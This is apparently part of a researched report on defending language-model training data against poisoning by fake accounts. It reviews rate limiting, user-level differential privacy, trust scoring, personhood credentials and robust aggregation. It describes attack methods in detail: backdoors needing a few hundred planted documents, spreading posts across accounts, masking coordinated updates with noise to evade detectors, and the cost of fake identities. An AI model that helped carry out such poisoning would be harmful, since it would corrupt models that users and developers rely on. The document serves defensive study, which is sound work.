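A quota normally requires the data collector to recognise each contributor, which also lets it build a profile of everything that person sends. Anonymous rate limiting avoids this. Catarineu, Claßen and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection*, describe a system that a few million people were using, including for search queries that helped improve the Cliqz search engine. It works as follows:

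1. The user proves an identity once and receives a secret credential.
2. The user's software signs each message together with a label, which consists of the name of the rule, the current period and a number from 0 to *N* − 1.
3. The collector can tell that two messages came from the same user only if their labels are identical.

With a quota of five messages a day, each user has five possible labels daily. A sixth message has to reuse one of them, so the collector can spot and drop it. The collector never learns who sent the first five or whether they came from the same person.

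The researchers' example for search queries lets a user send five queries a day, but any particular query only once a day. The limit on repeats works like deduplication and has the same weakness, because an attacker could get around it by sending "hotels in paris" and then "Hotel IN PARIS". The software therefore has to standardise the wording before it builds the label.

The system does not check whether a message is true, and it treats each identity as a separate person. Catarineu and colleagues say that it protects against Sybil attacks only to the extent that identities are hard to create. Users have to renew their credentials every three days, and since renewal is not anonymous, the operator can look for suspicious patterns then. But renewal also resets the quotas, so people can answer a survey twice if it runs for longer than the credentials last.

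Newer systems are faster but still depend on the check at registration. *STAR*, by Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2026), handles about 13,900 requests per second on each processor core by checking credentials in a protected part of the server's hardware. They prove that *N* registrations cannot get more than *K* × *N* requests accepted in one period, the same limit as *kq*. They rely on the identity check to stop Sybil attacks, and suggest using certificates tied to a physical device for that check.

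Another protocol, *ACDC*, lets honest people submit data anonymously but identifies anyone who tries to submit several reports. It builds on an early form of digital cash in which spending the same coin twice reveals the spender. Presumably, somebody still has to ensure that each person receives only one supply of coins.

### User-level differential privacy

The quotas discussed so far limit how much data an account can supply. User-level differential privacy instead limits how much an account can change the model. It is meant to prevent anyone from working out whether a particular person's data was used in training, but the same limit applies to someone trying to poison the model.

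During ordinary training, each example suggests a small change to the model's parameters, called a gradient. In the user-level method that usually worked best for Charles and colleagues, each training step goes like this:

1. The developer picks a random group of *M* users.
2. For each user *u*, the software averages the gradients from some of that user's examples. The result is gᵤ.
3. If gᵤ is longer than a fixed length *C*, the software shortens it to *C*. This is called clipping.
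4. The software adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise and divides by *M*.

change to the model = (sum of clip(gᵤ, C) + noise) / M

One account can move the model by at most *C*/*M* in a step, whether it has written ten posts or 10,000. The noise then makes it hard to detect the effect of any single account. But ten fake accounts in the same group can move the model ten times as far.

Many differentially private training systems clip and add noise for each example instead of each user. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) points out that this gives weaker privacy to people who contribute more examples. For the same reason, an attacker who posts more from one account gets more influence, so example-level privacy does not work as an account quota.

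*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) notes that Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's Siri have used differential privacy in federated learning, where people's devices compute the updates and keep the raw data. A quota on influence is therefore practical in some products, though their models have usually been much smaller than the ones behind leading chatbots.

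### What happens when one person holds several accounts?

Differential privacy comes with a mathematical guarantee. For any possible outcome of training,

P(outcome with one user's data) ≤ eᵋ × P(outcome without it) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is normally tiny. The guarantee covers one account. In Xie and colleagues' formula for an attacker with *k* accounts, ε becomes *kε* and δ also grows. Because ε is in the exponent, the protection weakens very quickly as *k* grows.

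Suppose a model trained on clean data has a 0.1% chance of showing the behaviour the attacker wants. The table gives the highest chance the guarantee allows after the attack, ignoring δ.

| Fake accounts | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.74% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 40% |
| 5 | 15% | No limit |
| 7 | No limit | No limit |

The developer would need an ε of about 0.08 to give the same protection against 13 accounts that ε = 1 gives against one. The strictest ε in Charles and colleagues' language model experiments was 1.

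Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, looked at the problem from the attacker's side. They measured how far the trained model is from the attacker's goal, and proved that reducing this distance by a factor of τ requires changing at least

(1/ε) × ln τ

items in the training data, when δ is zero. With ε = 0.1, a tenfold reduction takes at least 24 items. With ε = 2, the minimum is two. Under a user-level guarantee, the same formula would count accounts.

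These are limits on the most damage an attack could do, so "no limit" in the table does not mean that seven accounts would succeed. In Ma and colleagues' experiments on simpler models, attacks did less damage than the theory allowed. A language model trained with user-level privacy might resist many more accounts than the guarantee covers, but the developer could not use the guarantee to prove it.

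### What does the noise cost in accuracy?

User-level privacy needs much more noise than example-level privacy, and Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, say that the problem gets worse as models grow. They still fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model with user-level privacy, and it predicted text from Stack Overflow and CC-News better than it had before fine-tuning. They had pretrained the model without privacy, so the noise affected only what it learned during fine-tuning.

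A higher cap on examples per user keeps more data but requires more noise to hide the heaviest contributors. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) recommends allowing more than one example per user in many cases, because a larger and more varied dataset can reach the same level of privacy with less noise.

Training with differential privacy can have a large effect on a model's factual knowledge. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that Google pretrained with differential privacy at ε = 2. They asked it and several other models to write encyclopedia articles, then used software to measure the percentage of correct claims.

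| Subject of the articles | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | VaultGemma (private) | GPT-2 XL (2019, not private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 51.9% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Science | 50.4% | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Random Wikipedia topics | 26.6% | 22.0% | 17.6% |

On science, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, which was too old to have trained on the articles in question. Fine-tuning with differential privacy also gave lower accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning. A 6-billion-parameter model got 32.9% of claims about AI right before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 33.8% after private fine-tuning at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. These fine-tuning experiments protected passages of 512 tokens, and protecting whole users would probably have reduced accuracy further.

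In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small older model, on invented facts for 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it. At ε = 13 or lower, the model learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass.

Differential privacy therefore suppresses rare information whether it is honest or planted. If ten specialists know something about an unusual disease, the model may never learn it from them. A false claim from 5,000 fake accounts looks like common knowledge, so the model is more likely to learn it. Stronger privacy is not always safer. Xie and colleagues found that adding too much noise reduced the number of predictions they could guarantee to be correct under attack, because it made the model less accurate.

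### What quotas cost honest contributors

The most active honest writers lose the most under a quota. If a user has written 2,000 good answers, a cap of 20 discards 99% of them. The developer could keep the 20 answers with the most votes, but fake accounts can vote too. Picking 20 at random avoids that problem, although it may leave out the best ones.

Per-author caps are hard to apply to scraped text, because much of it has no reliable author name. A developer could cap all unnamed text as if one author wrote it, but that would discard most of the web. If the developer instead treated every unnamed comment as the work of a different person, the cap would not limit an attacker. Per-account quotas are much more practical for labels, ratings and licensed posts.

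Quotas also encourage attackers to create more accounts. An attacker can split 1,000 posts about one brand across 50 accounts, and 20 posts from each look much more ordinary than 1,000 from one. A quota is therefore most useful on a platform that also makes accounts hard to create and looks for groups of accounts run by the same operator.

A developer can reduce the loss of honest data by giving accounts different caps. The algorithm in *Scalable contribution bounding* allows this, so a writer with a long and credible record could contribute 2,000 items and a new account only five. The attacker would then have an incentive to build or buy accounts that qualify for the higher cap.

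## Can influence be tied to trusted people instead of accounts?

Quotas limit what each account can contribute, but an attacker can still gain influence by adding accounts. Trust scores and proof of personhood are meant to prevent this. A trust score sets an account's influence according to the evidence that a distinct person is behind it, so a thousand accounts without that evidence may count for no more than a hundred. Proof of personhood checks that an account belongs to a distinct person, so a platform can limit each person to one account or a few.

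### How does Tournesol decide whom to trust?

Tournesol is a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which they would recommend more widely. Its software, Solidago, turns the comparisons into a public score for each video. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024), in *Solidago*, describe how it gives each user a trust score between 0 and 1:

1. Tournesol gives a score of 1 to users who confirm an email address at a domain where one person cannot easily get many addresses, such as the World Health Organization's. Addresses that anyone can create in bulk don't count.
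2. Users vouch for other users.
3. The software divides each voucher's trust equally among the people they vouched for and a "sink", which counts as five extra people. Trust that goes to the sink is lost.
4. Each vouch passes on 80% of its share.
5. The software adds up the trust each user has received and cuts any total above 1 back to 1. It repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

In symbols, the trust of user *v* is

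Tᵥ = min(1, Pᵥ + 0.8 × Σ Tᵤ / (5 + nᵤ))

where P is 1 for users with an accepted email address and 0 for everyone else. The sum covers everyone who vouched for *v*, and nᵤ is the number of people that voucher *u* has vouched for. The table shows what a fully trusted user can pass on.

| People vouched for | Trust each receives | Total passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.40 |
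| 20 | 0.032 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.0008 | 0.80 |

With the sink, a second vouch lowers the value of the first only from 0.133 to 0.114. Without it, the value would halve, giving people a reason to stop at one vouch. The cap of 1 prevents anyone from counting for more than one person, however many people vouch for them. A user can reach the cap with eight vouches from fully trusted users who have vouched for nobody else.

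An account has a score above zero only if a chain of vouches connects it to someone with an accepted email address. A thousand fake accounts that vouch only for each other all score zero. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric reputation system can resist Sybil attacks, while some asymmetric ones can. A symmetric system scores accounts only by the pattern of links between them, so an attacker can copy the whole community with fake accounts, and the copies will score as well as the originals. Tournesol's system is asymmetric because it treats users with accepted email addresses differently from the start. But somebody has to choose who these users are, and people at large institutions are more likely to qualify than equally honest people elsewhere.

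### How much damage can one voucher do?

An attacker might hijack a trusted account, or a trusted user might turn out to be dishonest. Hoang and colleagues prove a limit on what that user's vouches can add:

Σ |Tᵥ − Tᵥ⁻ᵘ| ≤ β / (1 − β) × Tᵤ⁻ᵘ

Here β is the share that each vouch passes on, and the superscript −u marks the scores that users would have if *u* had vouched for nobody. Removing one user's vouches changes everyone's trust, added together, by at most a fixed multiple of that user's own trust, which is 4 when β = 0.8.

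The 4 comes from adding up successive rounds of vouching. In the worst case, a hijacked account vouches for thousands of fake accounts and passes on almost 0.8 in total. Those accounts vouch for thousands more and pass on almost 0.8 of that, or 0.64, and so on. The sum 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + ... is 4. Including the hijacked account's own score of 1, the attacker has the influence of at most five fully trusted people, whether the account supports 100 fake accounts or a million.

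Careless vouching may be a greater danger than hijacking. If a fully trusted user vouches for one fake account and nobody else, that account gets 0.133 of a trusted person's influence and can pass on up to four times as much, for a total of up to 0.67. If a hundred users each made this mistake, the attacker would gain the influence of up to 67 trusted people. On Renren, people accepted 26% of friend requests from fake accounts. Users would probably vouch more carefully than that, but the theorem doesn't help if they are careless.

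### What influence do unverified accounts keep?

Tournesol's users wanted people without a trusted email address or a vouch to have some say. Solidago therefore gives every account that rates a video a minimum weight, but limits the extra influence this creates. An account's extra influence is its weight minus the trust it has earned. For each video, the total may be at most

2 + 0.1 × (total trust of the people who rated it)

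If ten fully trusted people rate a video, the allowance is 2 + 1 = 3. If 100 accounts with no trust also rate it, each gets a weight of 0.03, and if 1,000 do, each gets 0.003. Either way, their combined weight is 3, compared with 10 for the trusted raters.

| Fully trusted raters | Allowance for unverified accounts | Their share of all influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 52% |
| 10 | 3 | 23% |
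| 100 | 12 | 11% |

The allowance protects popular videos well but obscure ones poorly, because unverified accounts can outweigh the trusted raters when there are two or fewer of them. An attacker can also use the allowance to dilute the influence of honest newcomers. If ten honest unverified people share an allowance of 3, each has a weight of 0.3. If an attacker adds 990 fake accounts, each person's weight falls to 0.003.

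Users can rate a video privately, which may protect them from retaliation by an employer or a government. Solidago gives private ratings half the weight of public ones, because outsiders can't check them for manipulation.

### How far can a few raters move a score?

Weights limit how much each rater counts, but the result also depends on how the software combines the ratings. If only one person has rated a video, the average and the median both equal that person's rating. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proposes a requirement called Lipschitz resilience to prevent this. A voting system meets it if removing any one voter changes each item's score by at most a fixed amount, *L*. *F* malicious voters can then move a score by at most *F* × *L*.

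The average and the median both fail this requirement. The researchers' alternative is a modified median, which picks the score *z* that minimises

z² / (2L) + Σ |z − θₙ|

where θₙ is the rating from voter *n*. The first term pulls the score towards zero, and the pull gets stronger as the score moves away. Each voter pulls it towards their own rating with the same strength, however extreme that rating is. With *L* = 0.1, a lone voter who gives a rating of 1,000 moves the score from 0 to 0.1.

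On its own, Lipschitz resilience only limits the influence of each account. When *L* is 0.1 and every account has a full vote, 1,000 fake accounts can move a score by up to 100. Solidago combines it with trust scores, so the limit depends on the accounts' total weight instead of their number. The unverified accounts in the earlier example have a total weight of 3. Tournesol uses *L* = 0.1, so they can move the score by at most 0.3 in the final combining step. On Tournesol's displayed scale of −100 to 100, this could raise a video's score from 0 to about 29.

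The same limit also delays the effect of honest votes. If only a few people have rated a video, its score stays near zero even when they rightly love it. Allouah and colleagues also designed a method that gives the ordinary average once enough people have voted. For ratings between −1 and 1 and *L* = 0.1, that takes 80 voters.

### Would this work for training data?

Both systems have a mathematical guarantee, but there is less evidence from tests. Hoang and colleagues simulated untrustworthy users who rated everything the opposite way from honest users. A strict limit on influence worked best when many users were untrustworthy, while a looser one was more accurate when most were honest. The untrustworthy users vouched for one another, but the simulation, as described, left out the system's two main weaknesses. No honest users vouched for untrustworthy ones by mistake, and everyone with an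 accepted email address was assumed to be honest.

Tournesol has used Solidago since September 2023. By the time of the paper, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of about 35,000 videos. This shows that the method works at a moderate scale, but not that it has survived a determined attack. The malicious voters in *Robust Sparse Voting* gave random scores, a much weaker attack than a coordinated campaign for one item.

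All of these tests used ratings, which software can weigh and average, so the most natural uses in AI are labels and leaderboard votes. Chatbot ratings are a harder case because usually only one person rates each answer. Without a trusted rater, unverified accounts have all the influence, as in the first row of the table.

Posts used for pretraining aren't averaged, but a developer could use trust scores to decide how many to keep from each account. Suppose it keeps 20 posts from each fully trusted account and proportionally fewer from the rest. A hijacked account and the fake accounts it vouches for could together have as much trust as five fully trusted accounts, so they could contribute about 100 posts. Three such groups could contribute about 300, which might be enough for a simple backdoor if that takes only 250 documents.

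Solidago's allowance for unverified accounts would be far too large here. On a forum with 10,000 fully trusted writers, it would equal the influence of 2 + 1,000 = 1,002 such writers, or about 20,000 posts. An allowance of roughly a tenth is reasonable for a vote, where the result depends on each group's share, but not against a backdoor that needs a fixed number of documents. A developer could drop the allowance, but would then lose every post by honest people nobody has vouched for.

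### What is a personhood credential?

When people can easily replace their online names, communities have reason to distrust every newcomer. *Manipulation-resistant reputation* cites work by Friedman and Resnick on avoiding this by giving people free names that they cannot replace. Proof of personhood is an attempt to do that. It supplies the trusted authority whose absence, Douceur argues, makes Sybil attacks possible.

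Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, set out what such a system should do. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities. They define a personhood credential as a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing who, and give two requirements:

- **One per person.** Each issuer gives a person at most one credential and checks from time to time that the original holder still has it.
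- **No tracking.** The holder appears under a different pseudonym on each service. Neither the services nor the issuer can link these pseudonyms, even if they work together.

To get a credential, a person passes a check that is partly offline, such as appearing in person or showing a document they had to appear in person to get. The person's device can then give a website a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement might be "I hold a valid credential that nobody has used on this site before". Adler and colleagues argue that these credentials should withstand even very capable AI, because AI systems can't pass as people in the physical world or forge the cryptography.

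They prefer several issuers, so that no single organisation controls who can take part. One person can then hold several credentials, but only a limited number. If a forum accepts four issuers and allows one account per credential, an attacker who wants 500 accounts needs the credentials of at least 125 people. In the cost example, the attacker needed only 500 phone verifications.

Bans would also become more effective. An attacker who loses an account today can usually register another for a few cents. If the forum blocks the credential behind the account, the attacker has to find another person whose credential they can use. Each ban would then permanently reduce the number of accounts available to the attacker, as well as raising the attacker's costs.

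### How can an issuer tell that someone is new?

An issuer has to check that each applicant is human and has not applied before, and the second check is harder. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) points out that if people can choose when to verify themselves, one person can come back repeatedly under different names. Some projects instead hold "pseudonym parties", in-person events that all take place at the same time so that nobody can be counted at two of them, though an attacker can still send hired stand-ins.

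Other projects rely on vouching. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) describes digital currencies that pay members a basic income, which gives people a strong reason to open extra accounts. Members certify each other under rules about the shape of the network and the timing of certifications.

Biometric schemes compare physical traits to tell people apart. World, a private project, scans a person's iris with its own device and then lets the person prove to websites that they are unique. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) reports World's own count of about 18 million verified people. That is a large number for a new system, but even if all of them used Reddit every day, they would make up only about 15% of its 121 million daily users.

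Governments already keep records meant to count each person once. Porcelli proposes using the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer by the end of 2026. An issuer would check the wallet and give its owner a fixed number of anonymous tokens for a given period. A website would accept a token without learning who spent it. If the website accepts several issuers, and issuer *i* gives each person kᵢ tokens, the number of visitors that one person can appear to be is at most

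N ≤ k₁ + k₂ + … 

This limit holds only if every issuer is honest and each person registers with each issuer under a single pseudonym. Today's wallets let a user delete a pseudonym and create a new one, so the limit currently applies to pseudonyms instead of people. Nobody has deployed the proposed design yet.

### What is Reddit doing?

Reddit had already announced plans to check that users are human after researchers secretly ran AI accounts on the site. According to Social Media Today, these accounts were better than people at changing users' minds on controversial subjects. On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, explained that the site will require proof that a human is behind an account only if the account seems automated, and may restrict accounts that fail (PPC Land, 2026). Signs of automation include unusually fast posting, according to TechSpot.

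Reddit is considering three kinds of check:

| Check | What it shows | Main weakness against Sybil attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey, which requires a physical action such as touching a device | A human was probably present | The same human can approve many accounts |
| Biometric service such as World ID | The account belongs to a distinct person | Few people are enrolled, and credentials can change hands |
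| Government ID, only where the law requires it | A document matches the user | Stolen or invented identities |

A passkey would stop some fully automated accounts but not an attacker willing to approve each account by hand. At five seconds each, one person could approve 500 in about 42 minutes. A biometric check would be much stronger, but only if Reddit also limited how many accounts each person could verify.

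The checks may also miss the accounts that matter most for training data, because an attacker who posts 20 ordinary comments from each account over several months doesn't need to post fast or behave like a machine. And Reddit is not trying to remove AI-written text from the whole site. Huffman said the company focused on whether a human account was behind the content, and left rules about AI writing to individual communities. A verified person can therefore paste in whatever a language model produces.

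### What are the objections?

Many Reddit users objected to the plan, and several said they would leave if the site made ID checks mandatory. Reddit says it will arrange the checks so that it never receives anyone's real identity. But people may not trust this promise, and Adler and colleagues warn that users could feel discouraged from speaking freely if they believe, even mistakenly, that somebody can trace their posts. A dishonest website could also ask users to upload identity documents on the pretext of renewing a credential.

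Another objection is that verification excludes people. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identification and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. If developers trained mainly on verified posts, models would learn less from these people, just as they would learn less from users who were wrongly banned. Verification could also exclude people a platform wrongly suspects. On Reddit, user reports can contribute to that suspicion, so a hostile group might report someone with an unpopular opinion until Reddit demands verification.

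A government that issues credentials could refuse them to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could create them for people who don't exist. Having several issuers reduces the first risk but increases the second, since one dishonest issuer is enough to let fake accounts in. In Porcelli's design, websites would have to stop accepting that issuer's tokens.

The strongest evidence against relying on proof of personhood comes from Idena, a cryptocurrency network that required its members to prove they were human by passing tests, all at the same time. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) examines the network from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. The tests verified humans, but groups of accounts under common control soon appeared. "Puppeteers" ran most of these groups and, at best, paid the participants to keep proving that they were unique. A forum summary, *The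 Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, reports that three parties controlled about 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards.

Idena paid its members, so they had a direct reason to sell their access. Reddit does not pay most users to post, but a marketer could. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the guarantees of systems like World ID hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share their credentials. Regular checks make a permanent sale harder, but Idena's experience showed that a paid participant can pass the next check too.

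Proof of personhood still limits renting. Porcelli notes that someone who rents out their tokens can't sell more identities on a website than they could use themselves. An attacker therefore has to find and pay many people, any of whom might report the scheme. This is harder to hide than a rack of SIM cards, though a large agency could probably manage it.

### How much does a false identity cost?

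There seems to be little published evidence on the price of renting a real person's credential, but there is some on false identities. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Web fraud enters a new age*, reports that complete "synthetic identities" cost as little as $200 on criminal marketplaces and can pass financial companies' customer checks. Criminals generally build these identities by combining real and invented personal details.

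At $200 each, identities for the 500 accounts in the cost example would cost $100,000, compared with about $640 for the whole attack with phone verification. Most pranksters and small companies could not afford that. But an attack that needs only 13 accounts would cost $2,600, and the cost per platform would be lower if the attacker could reuse each identity on several platforms.

The $200 is a minimum asking price, and an identity that passes one company's checks may fail another's. The price is also a poor guide to biometric schemes. An invented person has no iris to scan, so an attacker would have to recruit a real person or defeat the scanner.

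### Could proof of personhood travel with a post?

A check at sign-up helps an AI developer indirectly, by reducing the number of fake accounts on a platform. To give posts from verified accounts more weight, the developer would also need to know which posts those accounts wrote. There seems to be no published standard for including this information in a training set.

The platform would have to record whether the author had passed a check at the time of each post. Labeling only the account would be misleading, because someone could verify an account and then sell it. The platform would also have to say which kind of check it used, since a passkey is much weaker evidence of a distinct person than an iris scan.

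The label would then have to reach the developer with the data. A platform that licenses its data could include the label as a field in each record. If the developer scraped the page instead, extraction software would probably strip the label along with the menus and buttons. Anyone could also add a false label to their own website, so the issuer or platform would have to sign genuine labels cryptographically.

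Porcelli's design includes a signed badge that a website sends with each page. A crawler could store the badge, and a developer could check it later. But the badge shows only that a person vouched for the website's domain during a certain period. It doesn't show who wrote the comments on the page, or whether a person wrote the page at all.

Privacy makes it hard to combine verification with a data quota. Porcelli's basic design deliberately hides which posts come from the same person, even between two visits to the same website. Giving each person one pseudonym per platform would solve the problem within a platform, and the platform could apply the quota itself before handing over the data. But the developer still couldn't connect one person's pseudonyms on different platforms, so someone active on ten platforms would get ten quotas.

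Verification also can't be added to old posts whose authors have left. OpenAI's crawled data for GPT-6 Astra goes back to about 2013, long before any of these schemes were in wide use. Leaving out every unverified post would discard most of the web, so a developer would have to keep many unverified posts and treat verification as one reason to trust a post. An attacker could still plant text in the unverified posts.

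A label that increases a post's influence on AI models would make verified accounts more valuable to attackers. Companies that already pay people to recommend products on Reddit would have a reason to pay people with credentials more. The platform's reports to the developer would therefore have to cover rented and stolen credentials as well as fake accounts.

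## Can training tolerate fake contributors that nobody has identified?

Moderation, quotas and identity checks all let some fake accounts through. Robust training methods are designed to produce a good model anyway, without identifying the fake contributors. They work best when fake contributors are a minority and honest ones broadly agree, but language models learn from people who disagree about many things.

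### Why a median resists a few fakes

Suppose nine honest contributors propose changes to the same model parameter: 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2. An attacker then adds fake contributors who all propose 100.

| Fake contributors | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 10.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 31.5 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 47.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 53.1 | 100 |

A single fake contributor can ruin the mean, but the median stays within the range of honest values until fakes make up half of the contributors. Replacing the mean with a statistic like the median is called robust aggregation. The trimmed mean, another such statistic, drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. A minority of fakes can still push the median towards the edge of the honest range, which does more damage when honest values are further apart.

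In federated learning, each contributor sends an update that proposes a change to every parameter, and the server normally averages the updates. A robust server can instead take the median for each parameter, or use a method called Krum, which compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to its neighbours. A developer with licensed posts could do something similar by computing one update per account, but apparently nobody has reported doing this for a large language model.

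Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested these methods on a small model that predicts deaths in hospital. They divided real patient records among ten simulated hospitals, then added fake hospitals. The table gives the model's score, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column is for FoolsGold, which looks for fakes that resemble each other.

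| What the fake hospitals sent | Fake share | Median | Krum | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates from real records with deaths and survivals swapped | 33% | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| The same | 50% | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Random updates, nearly identical to each other | 50% | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Random updates, very different from each other | 33% | Held | Held | 0.46 |

The median and Krum withstood attacks when a third of the contributors were fake, but failed when half were fake and well coordinated. An attacker who knows which method the server uses can choose a strategy that defeats it.

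### Giving less weight to contributors who resemble each other

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduced FoolsGold. The paper first showed that an attack may need only two fake contributors. Ten honest contributors, each with examples of only one digit, trained a model to read handwritten digits. When two fake contributors submitted images of 1s labelled as 7s, the model read 96.2% of 1s as 7s. The fakes were only 2 of the 12 contributors, but they outnumbered the one honest contributor who had any 1s.

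FoolsGold assumes that fake contributors with a shared goal will send more similar updates than honest people do. It works as follows:

1. The server adds up each contributor's updates over time, because single updates vary a lot by chance.
2. It measures how closely the total for each contributor points in the same direction as every other total, and records the highest similarity.
3. It reduces the similarity score of a contributor who resembles somebody with a more suspicious record, to avoid punishing honest people who happen to look like a fake.
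4. It subtracts each contributor's highest remaining similarity from 1 to get a weight, and rescales the weights so that the largest is 1.
5. It pushes weights near 0 down to 0 and weights near 1 up to 1.

Suppose an honest contributor's highest similarity is 0.2 and a fake's is 0.98. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.02, or 1 and 0.025 after rescaling. Without the last step, 40 such fakes would together count as much as one honest contributor.

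FoolsGold stopped an attack by 990 fake contributors against ten honest ones. It did worst against a single attacker, because it detects attackers by their resemblance to each other. Fung and colleagues suggest combining it with a version of Krum, and the combination stopped both kinds of attack in their test.

An attacker can also disguise fakes by having one add random noise to its update and another subtract the same noise. The two updates then look different, but their sum still carries the attack. FoolsGold can counter this by comparing only the parameters that matter most to the model's answers. Fung and colleagues also designed an attacker that sends a poisoned update only when its fakes look sufficiently different. With a strict threshold, this attacker needed at least ten fakes for each honest contributor who opposed it, compared with just over one under ordinary averaging. FoolsGold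 can therefore force an attacker to use more fakes even when it doesn't prevent the attack.

### Learning without a central server

In decentralised learning, each participant combines its model with those of its neighbours, and no server receives all the updates. An attacker can spread out its fake participants so that no honest participant has two of them as neighbours. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) adapts FoolsGold to this setting in a system called SybilWall. Participants pass on signed records of other participants' models, so that each can compare its neighbours' models with those of more distant participants.

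In tests of SybilWall with 99 honest participants, adding more fakes generally made attacks less successful, because the fakes made each other easier to detect. But backdoors still grew stronger as training went on, and SybilWall could not stop a lone attacker. It also assumes that the attacker lacks the resources to train a separate model for each fake. Werthenbach and Pouwelse note that a click farm, with its many devices, might have them.

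Comparing every pair of contributors also takes a lot of computation on a large platform. Reddit's 121 million daily users form about 7 quadrillion pairs, and each update could be as large as the model. A developer would have to compare much shorter summaries of the updates.

### Why genuine groups may lose influence

*ProDiGy* (2025) points out that robust aggregation usually treats similar updates as a sign of honesty, whereas Sybil defences treat them as a sign of possible collusion. Either assumption can penalise honest contributors.

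FoolsGold may penalise people who agree with each other, such as members of a patients' group who all write about their illness. In one of Fung and colleagues' tests, it penalised one honest contributor as if they had colluded with an attacker. In Tertulino and colleagues' test, the varied fakes looked less alike than the real hospitals, so FoolsGold gradually took weight away from the hospitals until the fakes had all of it.

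The median instead discards unusual knowledge that only a minority of contributors have. Suppose 30 of 100 contributors write about a rare disease and their updates raise a parameter by 1, while the other 70 never mention it and leave the parameter unchanged. The mean update is 0.3, so the model would learn something about the disease by averaging, but the median is 0. The median would also block a backdoor from 30 fake accounts, because nobody else writes about the trigger. Like the noise in differential privacy, it limits the influence of rare content whether that content is real or planted.

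### The argument that safe large models are impossible

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, argue that no training method can make a large model both highly accurate and secure. The part of their argument about poisoning has five premises:

1. The most accurate models need huge amounts of text from ordinary users.
2. Those users differ widely in what they write.
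3. Some of the users are fake or malicious.
4. Training a model securely is at least as hard as estimating an average securely.
5. Any estimate of an average has an unavoidable worst-case error, which grows with the share of fake users and the differences among honest ones.

The fifth premise rests on a theorem. There are *N* users, *f* of them fake, and each supplies a list of numbers, or vector, of length at most Δ. No method can guarantee that

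(distance between the estimate and the honest average)² ≤ f²Δ² / (2(N − f)²)

for every possible set of vectors and every possible choice of which users are honest.

The proof uses two situations that look the same to the developer. Suppose 90 users submit −1 and ten submit +1, and the developer knows only that ten users are fake. If the fakes are the ten who submitted +1, the honest average is −1. If the fakes are among the 90, the honest users are 80 at −1 and ten at +1, and their average is about −0.78. The developer sees the same 100 numbers in both cases, so has to give the same estimate of the honest average. The two correct averages are about 0.22 apart, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.11 in one of the cases.

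### Do the premises hold?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that a billion people writing 300 words a day produce about 10¹⁵ words in a decade, a hundred times the roughly 10 trillion words in all books. But 10 trillion words is in the same range as GPT-6 Astra's text data, so a developer could rely much more on books and less on user-written text. However, El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider only some books trustworthy, and books contain little about recent events.

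Synthetic data, which a model generates for training other models, also reduces the need for users' posts, but the risk remains if the generating model learned from poisoned posts. In the rewriting experiment described earlier, most planted brand claims survived, though most triggers did not.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that training can resist poisoning if most users are honest and each supplies plenty of data of the same kind, but they argue that each person writes far too little for this, so even similar people's updates differ by chance. Their argument is probably strongest for matters of opinion, because people differ more on these. People would complete the sentence "the greatest tennis player is" in many ways, but they mostly agree on spelling and arithmetic. Matters of opinion are also the usual targets of belief manipulation.

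The theorem's premise that some users are fake is hard to dispute, given that Meta estimates that 5% of Facebook's daily users are. But the size of the theorem's unavoidable error depends on how many fake accounts remain in the training data, which no large developer seems to publish. Moderation and identity checks reduce that number, and therefore the error.

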